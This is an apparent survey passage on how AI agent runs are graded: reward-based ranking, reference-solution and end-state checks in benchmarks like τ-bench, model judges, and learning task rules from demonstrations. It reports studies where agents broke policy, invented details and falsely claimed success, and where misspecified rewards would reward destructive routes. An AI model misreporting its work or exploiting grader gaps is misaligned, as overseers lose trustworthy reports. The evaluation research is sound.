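Fuzz traces and DELTA both rank runs by reward, so neither can show that the reward function is wrong. If there is no penalty for trampling the flowers, a fuzz trace or challenger that crosses the bed earns more reward than an agent that goes round it, so both methods would report that agent as underperforming. Training it further on the higher-reward runs, as He and colleagues did with their agents, would teach it to trample the flowers.

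He et al. treat reward function design as a separate problem, and note that a developer can add a missing concern and run DELTA again. That helps only if someone notices what is missing, for example by checking whether the reward function ranks traces the way people do.

The Mario safety tests are closer to an independent check because they count lost lives and ignore reward. The researchers suspected that the 25-point penalty was too small to keep the agent with the largest action set safe. They tried giving positive rewards less often so that the penalty would matter more, but after 20,000 attempts safety was worse in every comparison but one. The new agents also performed poorly in general, so the cause may be poor learning rather than the size of the penalty.

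Mehta and colleagues compare the agent with a search program without using reward, and report an agent error if the program can reach the goal safely and the agent can't. In a task where three agents must spread out without colliding, they deliberately left the collision penalty out of the reward function, and errors rose from about 98 to 3,373 in roughly 10,000 solvable cases. In an aircraft task, however, a faulty reward function roughly halved the errors, because the agent happened to fly faster and so avoided collisions. Like the Mario safety tests, the method covers only the dangers that someone has listed.

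## Grading an agent's run against a reference solution

Fuzz traces and rival agents are useful baselines when a task gives rewards along the way. Most tasks for language-model agents don't, so benchmark designers often grade runs against the stored reference solution instead. This solution is usually a list of tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software.

Designers can compare a run with a reference solution in two ways. Path matching compares the agent's tool calls with the reference calls. End-state checking runs the reference calls in a fresh copy of the environment and compares only the resulting state, such as the contents of a database, with the state the agent left.

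### Comparing the path or the result

Path matching can be strict or loose. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines exact match as making the same calls as the reference solution in the same order, with none added or left out. In-order match allows other calls in between, and any-order match also ignores the order. Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference solution, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, uses exact match by default.

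Suppose a customer of an online shop wants a red bottle instead of the blue one in an order that hasn't shipped. The reference solution looks up the order, looks up the product to find the red bottle's item number, and changes the item.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same three calls | pass | pass | pass | 3/3 | 3/3 | pass |
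| Looks up the product before the order | fail | fail | pass | 3/3 | 3/3 | pass |
| Looks up the customer instead of the order | fail | fail | fail | 2/3 | 2/3 | pass |
| Also cancels a stranger's order, then restores it | fail | pass | pass | 3/5 | 3/3 | pass |
| Also cancels a stranger's order | fail | pass | pass | 3/4 | 3/3 | fail |

Looking up the customer is a good alternative if the customer's record lists the order. Every kind of path matching rejects it, but the end-state check correctly accepts it.

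When the agent cancels a stranger's order and then restores it, the end-state check wrongly accepts the run because the database ends up as it should, even though the stranger may have received an alarming email. Exact match rejects the run, but only because it rejects every departure from the reference. The looser matches ignore extra calls, so they accept the run even if the agent never restores the order.

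*τ-bench*, described in the next part, popularized end-state checking for conversations with customers. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making such benchmarks harder, defends this method on the grounds that the agent and the customer shape the run together, so nobody can specify the right path in advance.

Some benchmarks ignore the agent's path but don't inspect the end state either. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench grades a change to a record by the request the agent sent and never reads the record afterwards. A correct request would therefore pass even if the software failed to carry it out.

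### How τ-bench grades a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service assistants for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, has tools for reading and changing a database, and must follow a policy document.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The reference solution is a single call that returns the bottle. The score is

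$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference solution produces, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each is 0 otherwise. The agent can look up any information in any order.

Grading a run against a reference solution is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the customer's instructions to settle every choice that could affect the database, such as which card should receive a refund. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never passed. They acknowledge that a run can score 1 and still break the rules, for example if the agent issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

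The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), separately checks the database, the agent's actions, the information the agent conveys, and other requirements written in ordinary language. But *A Matter of TASTE* notes that the main score leaves out the action and communication checks in most tasks.

### A grader that compared the reference with itself

An end-state grader has to run the reference solution somewhere. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, October 2026) reports that τ-bench's reward function runs it in the database the agent has just used. The function takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database as the agent left it, resets the database, runs the reference solution, then takes a second hash and compares the two. The verdict is correct, but the function never restores the agent's version of the database.

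This doesn't affect τ-bench's own runner, which uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's evaluation software scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's result, so the grader was comparing the reference solution with itself. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs.

Chen corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded tool calls in a clean database, which gave 2,883 passes. Overall success, which also depends on the required strings, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay seems reliable because it reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses character for character.

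The fault had also distorted the comparison between agents, adding 24 points to one agent's score and nearly 34 to another's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third of the four agents, although its original lead had been too small to be meaningful.

Chen recommends known-answer controls, which are runs whose correct verdict the tester already knows. The reference solution must pass. An idle run, in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, must fail, and so must a run in which the agent recites the required strings without making the required changes. This simple test would have exposed the problem, because the idle run passed the database check under the faulty procedure.

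Chen combined such controls with checks on the database, such as scoring a finished run twice and requiring the same verdict. To test these checks, Chen planted faults in three versions of a grader. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed a grader's behaviour. Chen also devised the faults, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown faults the checks would catch.

### Wrong and incomplete references

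A grader could pass the reference solution, fail a run in which the agent does nothing, and still accept almost anything else. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore ran stricter controls on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. They made near-misses by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one argument, and harmless variants by adding, for example, an extra lookup.

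The grader graded every control correctly in 89 tasks. In another 33, it accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only about half of the near-misses. In the remaining 24, the reference solution makes no change to the database, as can happen when the right response is to refuse a request. A run that does nothing therefore passes the database comparison, and in 23 of these tasks it gets full marks because only that comparison counts toward the score.

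The grader never rejected a harmless variant, but this is weak evidence that each task has only one correct outcome. An extra lookup leaves the database unchanged, so adding one can't reveal whether a task has two acceptable final databases.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. On τ²-bench they disagreed on 11 of 112, and eight of those were successful runs that the benchmark had marked as failures.

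In one of the eight, a customer was cancelling two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The grader checked for "1628", a total that included the reservations being cancelled. The final database and all five expected tool calls were right, so the only mistake was in the reference answer.

The benchmark also passed runs that it should have failed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the expected final database was the same as the starting one.

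On BFCL, a benchmark for function calling, the experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts. Some of those runs had been failed for differences in punctuation or in parts of the final state unrelated to the task. Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed only one agent per benchmark, so these rates may not hold for other agents. An agent that finds unusual solutions would probably have more runs wrongly failed.

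Replaying a reference solution before release can confirm that its calls work and lead to the expected database state, but somebody still has to check that this is what the customer asked for. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customers with strong emotions, validated its reference traces by replay. It also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction.

### Solutions that only show a task is possible

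A benchmark can avoid the need for a single correct outcome by grading the agent with tests instead of comparing it with the reference solution. Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, gives each task a reference solution, called an oracle, and a separate set of tests. It uses only the tests to grade the agent. The reference solution shows that the task can be done and that the tests accept at least one way of doing it.

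This makes the tests the main source of error. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of these, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task was to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution that happens to leave the file unchanged passes such a test, so running it doesn't reveal the problem.

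Rerunning the reference solution is much better at finding tasks that have broken since release. Twelve of the repaired tasks depended on things like software packages or websites that had changed. Buchanan and colleagues found that cheaper language models often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, and relied on rerunning the solutions instead. They also set each task's resource limits to at least 1.5 times what the solution and its tests had needed.

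When a reference solution fails, the person running it may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own computers, and the reference solution failed in 22 of them. They excluded these tasks without counting them as defective, along with 11 others that produced no verdict or wouldn't start.

On the remaining 33 tasks, they cut the reference solutions short or damaged their output. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. Some of those 34 differed from the reference in ways that didn't matter, so an exact comparison with the reference result would have wrongly rejected them. The other ten accepted versions, spread over six tasks, broke a requirement that the tests didn't check.

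### When the route matters

Neither end-state checks nor Terminal-Bench's tests can detect every harmful step. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three language models on τ-bench and used GPT-5 to examine the full transcripts. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench passed contained a violation. Agents broke company policy, misstated it, invented details, or claimed to have done things they hadn't. No model completed more than 24% of tasks violation-free in all four attempts.

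GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, which is a reason for caution, although Cao and colleagues examined 131 of the cases by hand. Even if the problem is considerably smaller than the judge's results suggest, a company could hardly ignore it in an agent that handles refunds.

These results strongly support inspecting the steps an agent takes, but they support matching those steps to a reference solution much more weakly. An agent could match the reference exactly while lying to a customer about the refund policy, because a list of tool calls doesn't include what the agent tells the customer. Cao and colleagues also found tasks whose definitions leave out legitimate solutions, which strict matching would penalise.

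Path matching makes more sense when one step has to come before another. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends its strict mode for cases such as looking up a policy before authorising an action, but a rule that the lookup must come first would be enough. Requiring confirmation before every return would likewise catch the failure that Yao and colleagues describe, without dictating what the agent looks up first. The choice between matching a whole path and checking a specific rule matters even more if developers use the score as a training reward.

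### Scoring by milestones

Stage-wise scoring checks a run at several points without prescribing every step in between. ToolSandbox, an older benchmark, uses milestones a run should reach and "minefields" it must avoid. In the shop, changing the bottle would be a milestone and cancelling another customer's order would be a minefield. The agent that cancelled a stranger's order would fail at that moment, even if it restored the order afterwards.

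Writing milestones by hand takes work. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) has a language model draft several plans from the task description, without a reference solution. A program then discards plans that contain errors, such as tools that don't exist, and keeps the milestones that appear in most of the remaining plans, along with the order in which most plans place them. The agent gets credit for a milestone only after reaching all the earlier milestones it depends on. Other methods learn the required steps from several successful runs.

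On ToolSandbox, this approach separated the scores of four models about 85% more clearly than judging the whole trace did. It also saved nearly 18% of the steps by stopping runs that seemed beyond recovery. But a grader can separate models more clearly and still rank them wrongly. A majority vote also turns an unnecessary step into a requirement if the model habitually includes it in its plans.

### Asking another model to judge

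A language model can also read the trace and decide whether the run succeeded. This needs no reference solution, and the model can consider tone, honesty and other things that are hard to check by comparing databases.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, shortened each trace and gave it to a judge in a single request. The judge flagged a problem in 72% to 90% of 29 failed τ-bench retail runs, depending on the model. The set included no successful runs, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

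Model judges have particular trouble with agents that wrongly announce success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges systematically miss such runs on τ²-bench, and that a small trained classifier does better. One remedy is to give judges tools to check the agent's work. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges search the web and inspect the files, databases and documents that agents had left behind. Over 516 traces, these judges reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.72, about 0.13 higher than judges that only read the trace.

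Model judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent, which behaved differently each time, and some from the judge, which used newly generated criteria in each run. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge alone on another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, by submitting identical answers twice, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

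Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest using a model only where a program can't decide. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, programs check the state of the environment, and a model judges things such as the quality of the agent's explanations. The model can't overrule a failed state check. The benchmark's grades matched those of experts on 401 of 420 runs and were too strict on the other 19. These results are promising, but the designers built the tasks for this way of grading.

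Reference traces can also help test the judges. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes damaging a reference trace in one of nine ways, such as swapping a tool or removing a step, and asking the judge which version is better. One of the nine adds redundant steps to check whether the judge prefers longer traces. KC has so far reported results only for written answers, where a small model's accuracy ranged from 66% in Swahili to 83.5% in Hindi. With traces, the test also depends on the original being better than the damaged version. If the removed step was an unnecessary lookup, a judge that prefers the shorter trace is right, but the test would mark it wrong.

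## Turning several traces into a general task description

A reference solution shows one way to do a task, but not which of its steps the task requires. Several successful runs give better evidence, because a step that one of them skips can't be necessary. Developers can find the steps that all the runs share and check new runs for those steps. They can also search for a logical rule that the successful runs obey and that aimless behaviour would usually break.

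### Steps that every successful run shares

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) builds a checker from 2 to 10 passing traces. In its example, an agent that operates a computer through its screen has to open the code editor VS Code and search for text across files. Each trace is a series of screenshots, with the clicks and keystrokes between them. The method turns each trace into a graph, with screenshots as nodes and actions as edges.

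It then merges the graphs, which requires deciding whether two screenshots show the same state. Quick image comparisons, such as the share of pixels that changed, are enough for the clear cases. For the rest, a language model compares the images and judges whether they differ in a way that matters, such as a new error message rather than a new timestamp.

In the example, VS Code shows a loading screen in two of the three traces:

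```
Trace 1   Start Menu > launch > loading > main window > search dialog > results
Trace 2   Start Menu > launch >           main window > search dialog > results
Trace 3   Start Menu > launch > loading > main window > search dialog > results
```

The merged graph splits after the launch and rejoins at the main window. The method then finds dominators, a concept from compiler design. One state dominates a later one if every path from the start to the second passes through the first. The Start Menu, launch, main window and search dialog all dominate the results screen. The loading screen doesn't, because one path skips it.

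A new run passes if it contains the dominators in the right order and ends at the results screen. If the agent jumps from the launch to the search dialog, the run fails because it contains only four of the five required states. A run can skip the loading screen or include extra screens between the required states and still pass.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method by building a checker from three passing traces of a task that used a custom VS Code extension, then applying it to 25 more runs. Eleven runs succeeded, 11 failed because the researchers had left out the extension to simulate a product bug, and three failed because the agent made a mistake. The checker classified all 25 correctly, whereas the agent's own reports of success or failure were right about 82% of the time.

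This is an impressive result for three traces, but the benchmark was small and synthetic. Even if the runs were independent, a checker with a true error rate of 11% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 25 right. The method was much worse at explaining failures. It found the right cause for only one of the three agent errors and eight of the 11 product bugs. That is nine correct out of 14, while blaming the product every time would have given 11.

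### Where shared steps mislead

With so few traces, an optional step can easily look necessary. If a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs, the chance that it appears in all three training traces is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. The checker then treats it as required and rejects the 20% of correct runs that don't have it. The chance of this falls to 11% with ten traces and below 5% with 14. Most tasks have more than one optional step. If there are five, each appearing independently in 80% of correct runs, the chance that at least one appears in all three traces is about 97%.

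The checker can also be too lenient, because it allows extra steps. An agent could delete a file between opening the search dialog and showing the results, and the run would still pass if the final screen looked right. In-order matching against a reference solution has the same weakness. Collecting additional successful traces doesn't help, because they contain no deletions for the method to learn from. Sharma and colleagues leave learning from failed runs to future work.

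The method can even lose a step that every trace contains. Suppose one trace of the online shop task looks up the order and then the product, while another looks up the product first. If the program merges equivalent states wherever they occur, the merged graph has one path to the final change that includes only the order lookup and another that includes only the product lookup. Neither lookup is a dominator, so a run that skips both can pass.

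The garden example shows errors in both directions. Suppose the delivery robot's owner records two runs, the slow trace and the six-move route along row 2. The runs share four cells, which are also the dominators: the start, the cell above it, the cell above the door, and the door.

| New run | Required cells | Verdict | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along the bottom row | 2 of 4 | fail | flattened |
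| Right one cell, then up and over the bed | 2 of 4 | fail | intact |
| Along row 2, with a detour into the bed | 4 of 4 | pass | flattened |

The checker rejects a considerate route and accepts a destructive one. It rejects the run along the bottom row because the robot missed some cells, not because of the flowers.

### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

Temporal logic can express rules that a list of required states can't, such as "never delete a file" or "if you get wet, dry off before recharging". It adds terms like "always", "at some point" and "since" to ordinary logic, so a rule can refer to the order of events in a whole trace. Each rule divides the possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

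*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers such rules by comparing demonstrations with random behaviour. If every demonstration satisfies a rule that random actions would almost never satisfy, the demonstrator was probably trying to follow it. The demonstrations are only weak evidence of that intent when random actions would nearly always satisfy the rule too.

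Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $p$ the share of them that satisfy a candidate rule, and $q$ the probability that random actions satisfy it. The score of the rule is

$$n\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right].$$

This is the logarithm of the approximate likelihood of the demonstrations, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule. The likelihood comes from a model in which the demonstrator satisfies the rule with probability $p$ and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. If all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, the score is $n\ln(1/q)$. The method discards any rule that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random actions would, because otherwise a rule and its negation would get the same score.

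Suppose, for illustration, that random driving reaches the door in 10% of runs, reaches it without touching the flowers in 6%, and reaches it by way of row 3 in 1%. The percentage in the last row of the table is exact. With four equally likely actions, the chance of reproducing one of the owner's two demonstrated routes is $1/4^6 + 1/4^8$, or about 0.026%.

| Candidate rule | Demonstrations | Random runs | Score |
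|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is acceptable | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Reach the door by way of row 3 | 1 of 2 | 1% | 3.2 |
| Reach the door | 2 of 2 | 10% | 4.6 |
| Reach the door without touching the flowers | 2 of 2 | 6% | 5.6 |
| Copy one of the two routes exactly | 2 of 2 | 0.026% | 16.5 |

The trivial rule scores zero. A rule can score above zero even if one demonstration breaks it, so an occasional mistake by the demonstrator doesn't eliminate the right rule. But the rule that accepts only the examples scores highest. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when several nested rules fit the same demonstrations, the narrowest one always scores highest. The comparison with random behaviour therefore protects against trivial rules, but only the list of candidates can protect against overfitted ones.

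Their experiment used a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The researchers generated 930 candidate rules from a small grammar that could combine a few statements about tile colours but couldn't list individual routes. The best-scoring candidate was the intended rule: whenever the robot recharges after being in water, it must have visited a drying tile since it was last in the water.

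The search took about 95 seconds. Because the program always chooses the narrowest rule that fits, it had to calculate $q$ for only 172 of the candidates. The robot could also combine the new rule with its existing knowledge by requiring both to hold. The result is only a proof of concept, since the researchers had included the right rule in the list and chosen tile colours that were enough to express it.

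### Searching without a list of candidates

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later removed the need for a short list. Its method, DISS, searches among finite automata in the paper's experiments. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a trace one event at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the trace at the end. For example, it can use one state for "dry" and another for "wet".

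There are infinitely many automata, so DISS needs another way to avoid overfitting. It looks for the rule $\varphi$ with the lowest value of

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi).$$

The size is the length of the automaton's description. The surprise, $h$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a fairly competent agent following the rule would produce the demonstrations. The weight $\theta$, which was 1 in the experiments, balances size against surprise. An automaton that memorises long routes makes the demonstrations less surprising but is penalised for its size.

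DISS finds good candidates by inventing failed runs. In its main example, the wind blows an agent into the water, and the agent detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a more direct route was available. DISS therefore guesses that the direct route should be labeled a failure, and looks for a small automaton that agrees with this label. It repeats the process with other surprising choices, and sometimes returns to an earlier set of labels if its guesses don't help.

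The researchers tested DISS on an eight-by-eight grid. In one experiment, they gave it the recharging and lava rules and a single unfinished demonstration, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six attempts. In the other, they gave it two complete demonstrations and no rules. In both, DISS learned that the agent had to dry off between getting wet and recharging, and it found likely rules in far fewer attempts than two simpler searches did.

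The learned automata still classified some traces differently from the true one, largely because the demonstrations in that grid couldn't distinguish the learned automata from the true one. In a more extreme example the researchers give, an agent that must avoid lava can't learn that rule from demonstrations in a grid without lava.

### Why successful runs can't rule out a broader rule

Any run that satisfies a narrow rule also satisfies every broader one. If a robot always goes around the flowers, its runs are consistent with both "avoid the flowers" and "drive anywhere". More successful runs may make the broader rule look less likely, but they cannot contradict it.

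In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some families of rules, no guessing strategy can overcome this problem. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple version of the proof. A learner sees acceptable examples one at a time and guesses the rule after each. Every acceptable example eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

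Suppose the robot may circle the flower bed before delivering. The owner's rule might set a limit, such as "at most one lap" or "at most two laps", or it might allow any number of laps. A cautious learner always guesses that the limit is the largest number it has seen. If the true rule is "any number", this learner never stops changing its guess. A bolder learner eventually switches to "any number", but if it switches after seeing seven laps and the true limit is seven, no later example will correct it.

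A learner could go back to "at most seven" if it sees no runs longer than seven laps for a while. The owner could then show it eight laps, wait for it to switch to "at most eight", show it nine, and so on. Every example would be consistent with "any number", yet the learner would never settle on that rule. Every learning strategy fails for some rule in the family and some order of examples.

Johnson warns against reading too much into this theorem. It concerns families of rules, not single complicated rules, and it requires the learner to succeed with any order of examples, however contrived. An ordinary owner doesn't choose demonstrations to confuse the robot. The theorem shows only that success depends on something besides the successful runs, such as limits on the possible rules or assumptions about how the demonstrator chose the examples. It doesn't show that learning from successful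 runs will usually fail.

### What a limited set of rules changes

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which families of rules avoid Gold's problem. Each rule must have a finite set of telltale examples, and no narrower rule in the family can accept all of them. "Any number of laps" has no such set, because any finite collection of runs has a largest number of laps, and some narrower rule allows up to that many.

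A finite list of rules always meets this condition. For each narrower rule on the list, one example that it rejects and the broader rule allows is enough to tell the two apart. The learner can then guess the narrowest rule that fits everything so far, and will eventually be right if the true rule is on the list. This applies to the list of 930 candidates, but the learner may need many more than five demonstrations. Until the telltale examples appear, its guess may forbid things that the owner would allow.

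In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) limit the size of the rule instead of listing candidates. They look for an automaton with at most $n$ states that accepts all the examples. No other such automaton may accept only a proper subset of the traces it accepts. Their program starts with an automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a logic solver to find a narrower one until none exists.

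The number of states, $n$, largely determines the result. With one state, the only automaton that accepts the examples also accepts everything else, while with enough states, the narrowest automaton accepts only the examples. A useful rule has to be somewhere between these extremes, but successful runs alone aren't enough to determine how general it should be. Several automata may also qualify for the same $n$, and the program returns only one. That automaton describes the examples compactly, but it isn't guaranteed to be the intended rule.

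### What failed runs add

One rejected run rules out every rule that would accept it. If the owner rejects a run with eight laps, "any number" is wrong, and only the limits from zero to seven remain. A few more labelled runs will show which limit is right. As Johnson explains, Gold found that having both accepted and rejected examples makes a far larger class of rules learnable, including every rule that a finite automaton can express.

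Examples of failure are hard to collect. Roy and colleagues point out that nobody wants to gather cases of medical devices injuring patients or cars hitting pedestrians. DISS avoids this problem by generating its own failures, but like the method of Chou and colleagues, it can infer a rule from an accidental detour.

For less dangerous tasks, people can demonstrate what not to do. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019), people guided a robot arm carrying a pepper shaker across a table. "Careful" users kept away from every object, "normal" users avoided only cups, and "aggressive" users took the shortest path. For each type of user, the training data covered 20 table layouts with ten routes each, including routes that followed the user's preferences and routes that broke them.

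A neural network learned to predict whether a route was acceptable to each type of user, and the system identified the right type in 99% of cases. It could also adjust a default route to suit a particular user. But the researchers had defined the three types in advance and assigned one to each demonstrator, so the preferences were much more clear-cut than those of an ordinary household.

### Asking about the runs that matter

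Most failed runs are uninformative. For example, labeling a run in which the robot drives into the pond adds nothing if every remaining candidate rule already forbids it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) therefore lets the program choose which runs to ask about. The program keeps every rule of limited size that agrees with the answers so far, picks two that differ, and constructs a run that one accepts and the other rejects. A person then labels that run as acceptable or not, which eliminates one of the two rules and often many others.

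In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the program's best guess is that a delivery must eventually follow every pickup. It compares this with a stricter rule that forbids a second pickup before the delivery, and asks the user about a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, so the stricter rule becomes the new best guess. The program identified the correct rule after 16 labelled runs when the user hinted that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

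Roy and Huang prove that the program will find a rule equivalent to the right one if the right rule is among the candidates and the program compares all of them. In their experiments, it identified all 36 target rules from up to 5.1 million candidates. It started with ten labelled runs and needed an average of 6.2 more when it could request labels for any sequence of events. In four simulated environments, where it could request labels only for physically possible runs, it needed 2.5 more.

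The success rate depends on favourable conditions. A program simulated a user who never made mistakes, and the researchers set the limit on rule size just above the size of the correct rule. In practice, nobody knows that size. If the limit is too low, the learning program may settle on a wrong rule that agrees with every answer so far.

A final round of random tests can help catch this. If a rule is wrong about more than 5% of runs, it has less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the user on 60 new ones. The test runs have to resemble those the agent will produce later, or the figure is a poor guide to its future behaviour.

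Labels are also less reliable if the recording is wrong. A sensor might miss the moment when the robot touches the flowers, making a rejected run look the same as an acceptable one. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) account for such errors by considering every trace that differs from the recording in at most $k$ facts. They look for the smallest rule that fits at least one of these traces for each recording, while allowing a set share of recordings not to fit.

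In their tests, this recovered rules closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. However, the number of possible corrections grows quickly as more errors are allowed. A recording of eight steps with three yes-or-no facts per step has 25 versions if at most one fact may be wrong, and 301 if up to two may be. Allowing more errors also weakens the evidence. If the robot touched the flowers once in an approved run, the rule "never touch the flowers" still fits, because the program can treat the contact as a sensor error.

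All these methods need a vocabulary for describing what happens in a run, and in most of them a person chooses it in advance. In the garden example, one query about a run across the flower bed would resolve the ambiguity left by the slow trace. But if the vocabulary includes only the door and the pond, the program can't distinguish that run from one that goes around the bed, so it will never generate that query. *LATMOS* (2025) tries to avoid hand-chosen symbols by learning a task model directly from sequences of observations.

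## Which goals are consistent with a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same evidence as the methods that infer rules, but it infers a reward function instead. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the cost function it minimises.

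The observer has to assume something about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the goal. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally, meaning that no other behaviour would have earned a higher return. Real demonstrators make mistakes, but even perfect behaviour is consistent with many different goals.

### What each demonstrated action rules out

Suppose the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For example, one feature might be 1 in a flower bed and 0 elsewhere, so its weight is the reward for being in a flower bed. The observer knows the features but not the weights.

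If an optimal demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $a$ must be worth at least as much as any alternative $b$. An action's worth is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. This return is also a weighted sum, $w \cdot \mu(s,a)$, where $\mu(s,a)$ lists how often the agent will meet each feature, with later meetings discounted. The condition is therefore

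$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0.$$

Each inequality divides the possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side, a half-space. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, which researchers call the feasible reward set. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this set consists of the weights that satisfy the inequality for every state and every alternative action.

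### A grid of six cells

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) gives a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent receives $w_0$ for each white cell on its route and $w_1$ for the grey cell. The run ends in the top left cell.

```
top row       E  g  .        E end of the run (white)
bottom row    .  .  .        g grey cell   . white cell
```

From the top right cell, the demonstrator goes down, left along the bottom row and up to the end. This route has five white cells, while the direct route has a white cell, the grey cell and another white cell. The longer route must be at least as good:

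$$w_0(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4) \ge w_0 + \gamma w_1 + \gamma^2 w_0.$$

This simplifies to $w_1 \le (1+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)\,w_0$, or $w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0$. The demonstrator's other moves show that $w_0 \le 0$, because an agent rewarded for entering white cells would delay ending the run. If white cells carry any penalty, the grey cell's penalty must be at least 2.539 times as large. Knowing the demonstrator's choice in every other cell would add no further constraints.

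A demonstration that starts in the bottom row and passes under the grey cell is much less informative. A path through the grey cell would have been just as short, so the demonstration shows only that grey is no better than white and that neither is positive.

| White | Grey | Demonstration from the bottom row | Demonstration from the top right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | ruled out | ruled out |
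| −1 | −1 | consistent | ruled out |
| −1 | −2 | consistent | ruled out |
| −1 | −3 | consistent | consistent |
| −10 | −30 | consistent | consistent |
| 0 | 0 | consistent | consistent |

An agent that sees only the bottom-row demonstration may settle on −1 for both colours. If it then starts in the top right cell, it will drive straight through the grey cell, which the demonstrator would have avoided.

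In the garden, if the reward is undiscounted and depends only on the number of moves, the flowers, the pond and the delivery, assuming that the owner drove optimally implies that the reward per move is exactly zero. The six-move route along row 2 also delivers the parcel and spares the flowers, so the two extra moves in the slow trace can't have lowered the total reward. Extra moves can't raise it either, or the owner would have done better by wandering for ten moves. A robot trained with this reward would have no reason to hurry, even if the owner took the slow route out of carelessness.

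### Why so many reward functions fit

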